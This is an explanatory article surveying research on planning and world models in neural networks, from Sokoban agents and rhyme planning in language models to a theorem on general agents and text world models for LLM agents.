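| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
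|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86% | 49% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72% | 7% |
| Which box comes next | 74% | 6% |
| Which target comes next | 54% | 5% |

The probe for box movements correctly predicts over 90% of them 50 steps in advance. It is also the only probe with a strong influence on behaviour. Many of the failed interventions with this probe occurred when the new direction would have trapped a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it could produce any of the three alternative directions without an obvious trap, the success rate rose to 83%.

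The other probes predict fairly well, but using them to intervene has little effect on the network's behavior. This could mean that the network ignores the information or that the probes read it from the wrong place. For the player's movements, the second explanation is at least partly right. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified a more direct representation in the same network. Changing it redirected the player in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe on the same lenient measure.

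This representation consists of *path channels*, grids of numbers with one entry for each square of the board. Each channel mainly represents one direction of movement. A high number in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down when the player pushes it. If a box has to move down twice and then right twice to reach its target, the "down" channel has high numbers on the first two squares of the path and the "right" channel on the next two.

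The network builds such a path from both ends. It first activates squares next to the boxes and targets. Small sets of weights called *kernels* then extend each path, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two parts meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it if it leads nowhere. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Shorter paths usually win because they connect first.

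The kernels encode where a box will be after a push in each direction, so they amount to part of a transition function, which the network learned without being trained to predict the next state. Interventions confirm that the network relies on this mechanism. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the 37 other channels. Strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

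Researchers can give the network extra thinking time by showing it the opening position several times before letting it move. Six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, though more than 16 gave slightly worse results. During the extra steps, the plan in the activations became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which sometimes blocked the rest of the level.

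The network also gives itself extra time to plan. At the start of a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Its plans are worse than usual when it begins to circle, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments, and they improve about 60% faster than at other times. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circling.

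It is less clear whether the network searches in the usual sense of comparing complete plans. The 2024 study found no sign that it assigned values to complete plans. The later work shows fragments of paths growing, competing and disappearing, which achieves some of what search does without that comparison.

### Planning "an accountant"

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In latent planning, it would prepare for a later token without writing anything about it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for this. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (*forward planning*). The same representation must also cause it to write a context that leads up to the word (*backward planning*).

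The second condition excludes many cases in which a model only anticipates a later word. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whichever city it represented, so the representation of "Austin" did not affect the choice of "is".

The word "an" in "an accountant" provides a better test. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to choose "a" or "an" before it names the profession, and "an" is right only because "accountant" begins with a vowel. They then used auxiliary networks to split the models' activations into *features*, most of which respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced a *feature circuit*, a map of how parts of the computation influence one another.

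In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". They activated other features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Multiplying the same kind of feature by five in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a" made "an" much more likely. These interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to write by default.

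When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the features for "accountant" had a much weaker effect on the score of "an". Much of their influence therefore passes through intermediate steps, which counts against the simpler explanation that they happen to raise the score directly. Hanna and Ameisen consider it unlikely that the models treat "an accountant" as a single unit, because the models also choose between "is" and "are" according to a number that comes next, as in "there is 1 dog left".

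| Qwen-3 model size (parameters) | Choice of article | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | "An" in some of the cases that need it | Many more active in successes than in failures |
| 14 billion | "An" in over 80% of the cases that need it | Many active in both |

In the counting task, smaller models sometimes calculated the number correctly but still wrote "there are 1 dog". So models can develop the ability to work out a later word before they can adjust earlier words to it.

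### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. A rhyming couplet allows a longer test, because the second line must end with a suitable rhyme and the words before it should lead there naturally. A model could choose the final word early and write towards it, or improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end.

Anthropic researchers found evidence of the first strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) summarise the experiment in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The first line of a couplet was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before Haiku wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "a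 powerful habit". The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the example meets both conditions.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in the Qwen-3 models. They suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with its usual success rate of about 60%, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each second line and had the model supply that word again while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after lines written under steering than after the original lines.

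The Qwen-3 circuits suggest why. The rhyme has little effect on most of the second line as a model writes it. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then cause the model to retrieve the sound from the first line. A few circuits contained something closer to a plan, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also steered models towards a new rhyme, but then removed both the steering and the first line and asked for the last word of the second line again. The models still produced a word with the intended sound more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have pointed towards the rhyme.

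The conflict with Hanna and Ameisen may be smaller than it looks. Maar and colleagues can detect a slight influence of the wording because nothing else in their test points to the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering continues while the model chooses the last word, which could hide such an influence. A few words just before the rhyme may also be enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test. In Gemma 2 9B, the only model whose circuit they traced in detail, two attention heads carried the rhyme information and usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore compatible with models that plan a closing phrase but not a whole line.

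Researchers also disagree about where the plan is located. In Haiku, an intervention changed the rhyme only when applied at the line break, before the second line began. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for the same pattern in open models. Their probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families they tested. They then patched in activations from a first line with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line used that rhyme.

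| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Five of its attention heads accounted for most of the effect by copying the rhyme from the line's last word. The other models kept using the word they had to rhyme with. These results rest on only five pairs of first lines, but the contrast between the models is large, and steering experiments with more data gave the same result. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

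*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in open models with similar tools and found no plan at the line break. Injecting a word there never changed the rhyme. In 1,540 of the 1,545 lines that contained the injected word, it appeared at the very beginning, so the injection had affected the next word rather than a plan for the end of the line. The finding may still be correct for Haiku, but outside researchers cannot repeat it because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

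### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

The unused rhyme information at the line break illustrates a wider objection, that a probe may detect the present causes of a future word without detecting any preparation for it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, yet the model needs no plan to add two each time.

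This affects how to interpret studies that rely on probes. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats future tokens that probes can read from Llama and Qwen models as evidence of planning. In its random generation task, the signal fell sharply for tokens further ahead but grew as the models produced more text. The growth could reflect a firmer plan, or the longer text could have made the next items easier to predict.

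Some probes predict behaviour much further ahead. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. Using activations from partway through the reasoning, probes predicted with 64% to 91% accuracy whether a model was more likely than not to behave in a certain way, such as refusing a request. The researchers then had models draft several candidate sentences at each step and kept the one with the best predicted outcome, which gave them some control over the final behaviour. Because this method worked by selecting text, it did not test whether the models themselves used the information the probes read.

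### How far ahead the planning reaches

For text, the strongest evidence is for look-ahead of one word to roughly one short line. The choice of "an" in "an accountant" depends on the next word. In the carrot poem, Haiku's plan was in place about six tokens before the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues found a similar distance in code written by Gemma-2-2B, a model that improvised its answer to the same poem. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in code. Features for "1" influenced the model's choice of a comma eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket early and its program failed. The researchers detected no plan in other parts of the same tasks.

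Models show no sign of looking further ahead in general prose. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes' accuracy at eight tokens ahead was no better than guessing from word frequencies. A model may still have a plan for a general topic or conclusion, which a probe for exact words would miss. The result also doesn't limit the plans that a model can write out in its reasoning and then follow.

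The Sokoban network plans much further ahead, to 50 steps, and the difference in training may be part of the reason. During its training, each move it made affected the positions it faced next. A language model initially learns by predicting recorded text, one token at a time. Even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an", so poor preparation does little harm to its prediction of the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output encourages planning more. They also found that planning increased with size in models of up to 14 billion parameters, while the largest open model in the rhyming studies has 70 billion. The distances measured so far may therefore underestimate how far ahead the much stronger models of late 2026 plan.

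## What skilled behaviour proves about an internal world model

To study a network's activations, researchers need access to them and some idea of what to look for. They can also ask what an agent must have learned to do what it does. A reactive policy can explain success at one task, but success at many different goals is harder to explain that way. Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind formalised this argument as a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

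The folder example illustrates the basic idea. If an agent switches from archiving to deleting when the penalty for archiving exceeds 5 units, an observer can infer that it acts as if deleting had a 5% chance of incurring a 100-unit penalty. The theorem uses goals instead of penalties.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and the transition function never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

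A *sub-goal* requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or at any later time. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of $n$ sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

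The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. On every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would complete a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must complete it at least 54% of the time. The theorem's only assumption about the agent's design or training is that its policy involves no randomness.

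Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a program on a server keeps going down, and an observer wants to know the probability $P$ that restarting it works. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. The agent can press button A and then try to restart the program on five occasions when it is down, with at most $k$ of the attempts working. Or it can press button B and do the same, with more than $k$ of the attempts working.

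After the first press, the agent behaves the same way in both cases. It waits for the program to go down or brings it down, restarts it, and repeats. The agent has no time limit and can always get back to the starting state, so nothing about the server matters except $P$. The first press commits the agent, so it should pick whichever result is more likely. If $P$ is 0.7, the probabilities are as follows.

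| $k$ | At most $k$ restarts work | More than $k$ restarts work | Better first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | B |
| 1 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | B |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | B |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | A |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | A |

The best choice switches from B to A at $k = 4$. An observer who sees an optimal agent switch there can conclude that $P$ is between about 0.69 and 0.87, since other values would move the switch. One estimate in the proof is the switching point minus a half, divided by the number of attempts, which gives 3.5/5 = 0.7, though the exact match is luck. More attempts narrow the range.

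The switching point is less exact for an imperfect agent. At $k = 3$, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ may press either button, because 47% is more than four fifths of 53%. At $k = 2$ and $k = 4$ the two probabilities differ too much for that, so the agent must switch at 3 or 4. The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

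### How accurate the recovered model must be

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first press adds one, so five attempts make a goal of depth 11, and 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. The table gives the largest possible error when $P$ is 0.5, where the bound is weakest.

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
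| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. According to the bound, an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 reveals as much as a perfect agent does at depth 11.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With a 5% probability, as for the unchecked folder, the error at depth 101 can be 3.1 percentage points even for a perfect agent, so the estimate could be 1.9%, just below the 2% at which deletion becomes the better choice. With a 0.1% probability, the possible error is more than four times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, or agents with short goals, need not learn unlikely transitions at all. A cautious planner may most need to predict those transitions, such as an unlikely but serious outage.

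Richens and colleagues prove that an agent need not learn any of the probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes, meaning that its every goal is to be in a certain set of states right after its first action. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. If it always restarts the program when asked to get it running at once, the restart might work 90% of the time or 10%, as long as no other action works better. The proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value of $P$.

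### Agents that act randomly or see only part of the world

Most software agents cannot see the full state of their environment, and many choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between A and B always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The error bound is also looser. For a perfect agent, a probability of 0.5 and 50 attempts, it is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

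Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough when the policy is not random. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successful restarts and a run of failed ones. With $P = 0.7$, three successes in a row (34%) are more likely than a single failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are less likely. An optimal agent's choices in these two comparisons place $P$ between 0.68 and 0.72.

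The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. After its first choice, the agent can complete these goals by acting at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without noticing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the transition function. For instance, when every state looks the same, the true transition probabilities don't affect which policy is best. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long could also make the result false, because acting at random would no longer be optimal. Software agents usually work under time pressure and judge success by what they can observe, so the extension may not cover them.

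### A policy can encode a model without running it

Richens and colleagues' theorem proves that a policy contains the information in a world model, but they point out that it doesn't prove the agent uses a model to predict anything when it acts.

An agent could choose its actions from a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. It would satisfy the theorem's assumptions perfectly, and an observer could recover every transition probability from the table. But looking up an entry involves no rollout, and no single entry contains the number 0.7, which exists only in the pattern of many entries. A real network is far too small to hold such a table, so it has to compute its answers. An internal model would be an efficient way to do this, but showing that a network uses one requires evidence from its activations, as with the Sokoban network.

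The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against internal models altogether. In his view the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at it instead of predicting it. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots made of parallel layers, each connecting perception directly to action. One layer might stop the robot from bumping into things while another makes it explore. The layers did not communicate through a shared description of their surroundings, and the robots operated in ordinary offices without supervision.

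Such robots do not contradict the theorem, because they were not required to achieve a wide range of long goals. A robot that keeps looking can correct its course, but this doesn't help with the choice between A and B, which the agent must make before it sees any restarts. The theorem does not fully refute Brooks either. Brooks mainly objected to designs in which separate modules exchange representations, and the lookup table has no such modules. Zhu notes that even an ordinary policy can count as implicitly containing a world model, so part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

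Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, so training a policy directly does not avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. This conclusion follows for agents that must succeed at long goals without trying things out first. But an agent that may restart the program 20 times before it chooses a button can start with no knowledge of $P$.

### Whether real agents are general enough

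Many trained systems pursue only one reward, and their policies reveal much less about the environment. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an explainer from a project funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, quantifies this. In almost every environment, each state has exactly one optimal action, so specifying an optimal policy means identifying one of $A$ actions in each of $S$ states, which takes $S \log_2 A$ bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the full transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. A system could therefore play a single game at a superhuman level while knowing little about most of what could happen in it.

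Systems that do pursue many goals are rarely equally good at all of them. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect agent's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate eventually exceeds any fixed limit below 1 as goals get deeper. One reason is that small shortfalls compound over a long sequence of sub-goals, much as prediction errors add up over a long rollout.

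The original theorem holds despite some of this unevenness, because its proof uses only a small family of either-or goals. Lu and colleagues give a separate guarantee for each transition, based on goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. This suits tasks where only a few steps matter. For example, a web-shopping agent needs to predict what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be wrong about pages it never has to visit. However, their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent only where someone already knows the environment.

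Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the theorem's assumption, since every agent failed completely on some goals. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained agents. With goals of up to 50 repetitions, the recovered models' average error fell from 0.157 for the least-trained agents to 0.034 for the most-trained. Raising the limit to 600 repetitions only reduced the error for the least-trained agents to 0.155, because the procedure cannot extract knowledge that an agent lacks.

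These agents planned with explicit world models, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

The assumption that no mistake is permanent is also unrealistic for many tasks. If an agent deletes the only copy of a folder, no sequence of actions brings it back. The either-or goals would require the agent to delete the same folder 50 times, which it can't do once the folder is gone.

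### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another test of what a network has learned is whether it can use its knowledge for something new. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay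 where they are.

The researchers then used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to draw some conclusions rather than others from a few examples. A Newtonian learner would base its conclusions on the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets, each assigning values to orbits according to a different simple function of those quantities. They trained a copy of the network on each dataset and examined its predictions for new orbits. If the network relied on Newtonian quantities, the copies should treat two orbits alike when these quantities are similar and differently when they are not, but they often did the opposite.

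In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the strength of the force, then had a program search for a formula that fitted those predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The search method was not at fault, because it found the correct law in all five samples when the learner received the true masses, positions and velocities.

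Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks learn which moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. A transformer trained on game records proposed a legal move 99.9% of the time, but on new tasks, copies of it tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Knowing the legal moves is enough to predict a plausible next move, so training did little to make the network track the rest of the board.

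The probe can underestimate what a network has learned. By its measures, the trained Othello transformer did no better than an untrained one. But when both learned to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the untrained network was right 75% of the time and the trained one 96%, so the trained one had clearly already learned something useful about the board.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. The test used only five solar systems per model, so it is weak evidence even about those models, and we can infer little from it about the much stronger models of late 2026.

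### How a transformer arrived at forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the first network failed because of its set-up. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. When they examined the released network, they found that its tokens formed only a rough map of space, which would make distances hard to calculate.

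They made three changes in their own networks. They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own errors, and varied how many past positions it received. They then probed the activations for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. The table shows how much of the variation the best probes explained.

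| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

With a long view of the past, the network represented the orbit as Kepler did. With only two positions, it represented the force. Newtonian mechanics explains why. If $x_t$ is the current position, $\Delta t$ the time between observations and $a$ the acceleration, then for short intervals

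$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The network already has $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

The restriction to two positions makes the result less surprising, because it leaves the network little else to learn. Two positions are enough only because every sun in this dataset has the same mass. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the suns' masses varied up to tenfold, and a network would need more of the orbit to infer them. Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone and did not test whether their network would apply the force to new tasks, which the earlier network had failed to do.

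The experiments show that the same kind of network can learn either description, depending on how it is trained. The networks that were given more of the past represented ellipses and made better predictions, so a developer choosing on accuracy alone would pick Kepler's description.

### Why the theorem and the orbit experiments are compatible

The orbit networks had no actions to choose and no goals to achieve, so the theorem does not apply to them. An ellipse and a force law predict the same path for an undisturbed planet, and success at predicting that path cannot show which one a network uses. An agent that had to steer a spacecraft to many destinations would be in a different position. After each engine burn, the ellipse that fitted its earlier path would be wrong, so the agent would need to know how burns change its course. (Medical forecasting has a similar gap between predicting how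 patients will fare and predicting what a treatment will do.)

The two lines of work also use "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition function, even a patchwork of unrelated rules, as long as the rules together give the right probabilities for every state and action. By that standard, the first orbit network already had a good model of undisturbed motion. Vafa and colleagues set a stricter test, looking for a description of the state that the network reuses when it learns a new task. The theorem does not imply that a capable agent has such a description.

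A patchwork may be enough for a planner considering familiar actions in familiar situations. Liu and colleagues suspect that prediction far outside the training data requires the underlying mechanism. For example, if a second star passed through a solar system, Newton's law would still give the force on each planet, but an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions would not predict the change in its orbit.

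## Language models predicting what their actions will do

A language-model agent acts by writing text that runs a command, clicks a link or calls a program, and then it reads the result. To simulate an action, it has to predict that result before acting, which researchers call *next-state prediction*.

Ordinary language-model training comes close to teaching a model to predict the effects of actions. The training text can include logs of agents at work, in which actions alternate with the environment's responses. Zhu points out that learning to predict such a log token by token can produce both a policy and a world model. The network learns what agents do in a given situation by predicting the actions, and what follows from an action by predicting the responses.

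*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these *text world models*, which take a state and a proposed action and describe the next state. In a text game, that description is a line or two, such as "You open the drawer and see a knife". For software, it is the output of a command. For a website, it is a whole page, which may run to thousands of tokens even if the click changed only a few. Web models therefore often predict just the change, such as "the basket now holds one item". The survey cites a comparison in which descriptions of the change worked about as well as full pages for scoring actions a short way ahead, but deteriorated fastest over longer rollouts.

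### Proposing, simulating and scoring

An agent can use a text world model to compare several actions before taking one. Suppose an agent in a text game has to put a clean plate in a cabinet, and it is standing at the cabinet holding a dirty plate.

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The world model predicts the observation that would follow each of them.
3. A *critic*, a network that estimates the policy's chance of eventual success from a given state, scores each predicted outcome.
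4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, reads the real observation and starts again.

The scores might look like this.

| Proposed action | Predicted observation | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plate in the cabinet | The plate is in the cabinet | 20% |
| Go to the sink | You are at the sink, which is empty | 70% |
| Open the fridge | You see an apple, two eggs and a tomato | 45% |

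Putting the plate away produces the scene most like the goal but leaves the plate dirty. Opening the fridge produces the most new text without bringing the agent closer to the goal. The agent can't tell which action is best from the predictions alone, so the loop depends on the critic as much as on the world model.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured how much this loop helps in ALFWorld, a text game of such household tasks. They built the policy, world model and critic from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The policy proposed four actions at every step of 274 games.

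| How the agent chose among the four proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| The most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Best predicted outcome, untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Best predicted outcome, trained world model | 66.4% |
| Best true outcome, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

The trained model's predictions added 9.5 of the 13.5 points that perfect one-step predictions would have added. They were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A model cannot deduce what is in a closed drawer, for example, although it can guess from what drawers usually contain.

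The critic was the weaker part. Gao and colleagues tested it on pairs of actions with different measured success rates, and it ranked the better action first in only 57% of them. On the quarter of pairs where its scores differed most, it was right 71% of the time. It was also right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action had led to success in all three trials and the other in none. The loop therefore probably helps most at the few steps where the choice of action matters a lot, and does little at the many steps where the options are almost equally good.

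### How accurate text world models are

Wang, Todd and colleagues ran an early test in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), asking GPT-4 to predict state changes collected from text games. They found its performance impressive but judged it an unreliable simulator. Later work suggests that much of this unreliability came from a lack of suitable training.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven existing models with two small ones that the researchers trained to predict an environment's replies. It used five environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (an imitation shopping site) and StableToolBench (replies from software tools). For each of the first four, the training data were 40,000 to 70,000 sessions in which GPT-4o acted as the agent. A prediction counted as correct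 only if it matched the real reply exactly.

| World model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99.9% | 98.6% | 71% | 79% | 49% |

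Exact matching understates what the untrained models know, because it marks a correct prediction wrong if the wording differs. Three examples raised GPT-5's score in ScienceWorld from 13% to 49%, probably by showing it the format, since so few examples can hardly teach a model how a simulated laboratory works. The trained model's lead therefore comes from knowing both the environment and its phrasing.

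The near-perfect scores also depend on information that an agent may not have. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including objects the agent could not yet see. An agent exploring an unfamiliar kitchen has no such description, so the 26% accuracy that Gao and colleagues measured for newly revealed objects is a better guide to how well it could predict what it will find.

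To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks inside the world model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the replays' success rate by the agent's normal success rate. GPT-5, for example, normally completed 91% of ALFWorld tasks, and its replayed actions completed 87%, a ratio of 0.95. Across seven agents, the ratio for the trained Qwen world model averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, so errors rarely built up enough to make a plan fail.

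In WebShop the ratio was only 0.67. The model had to invent the products that a search would return, and an agent cannot buy an invented product in the real shop. When the rollout started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A planner can therefore gain a lot by looking up the facts it cannot predict and simulating only the rest.

Accuracy also depended on which agents the training data came from. GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, often took actions that GPT-4o would not have taken, and its ratio in WebShop was 0.16. In a separate ScienceWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 GPT-4o sessions with 1,000 from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, while the average for agents that were among the four hardly changed. A planner needs predictions for bad actions so that it can reject them,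 but recordings of competent agents contain few bad actions. The server's logs had the same weakness.

The predictions helped agents most directly at WebShop's checkout, which ends the task even if the basket is wrong. Li and colleagues had each agent simulate the purchase first and buy only if the world model predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%, GPT-5's from 51% to 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, the gains for GPT-5 and Claude shrank to about one percentage point or less. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking puts the agent in situations unlike those in the training data. In the version published in 2026, they also report a 15% gain in ScienceWorld from training an agent to predict outcomes before training it to act.

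### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the world model as a program, which then makes the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes the language model in this design as the author of the world model. The program might be Python code or a description in PDDL, a language for planning problems that specifies what each action requires and changes. For the server in the first section, one rule might be that deleting a folder requires the folder to exist, frees its space, and stops every program that reads it.

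Such a program gives the same answer every time, people can read it, and a search procedure can run it thousands of times with little computation. But if the author left out the part about programs that read the folder, every rollout will contain the same mistake. The approach is better suited to environments with exact rules, like games and software, than to predicting how a customer will respond to an email.

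The usual check is to start the program from a recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare the result with what happened. A mismatch points to a faulty rule, which the language model can then rewrite. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra did this unprompted in an unfamiliar maze game. It began with a program for finding routes, added combat rules when it met guards, and then modelled the patrols' movements. Another program compared the predictions with what the model observed.

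The choice of test cases determines which errors a test can find. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) rebuilt the rules of seven planning problems as code and replayed 1,006 known solutions, all of which worked. This shows that the code allows the moves those solutions need, but not that it blocks impossible moves, because the known solutions contain none. A planner would quickly find any impossible moves the code allowed, for the same reason that search exploits the errors of a learned model.

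### When agents decide for themselves whether to simulate

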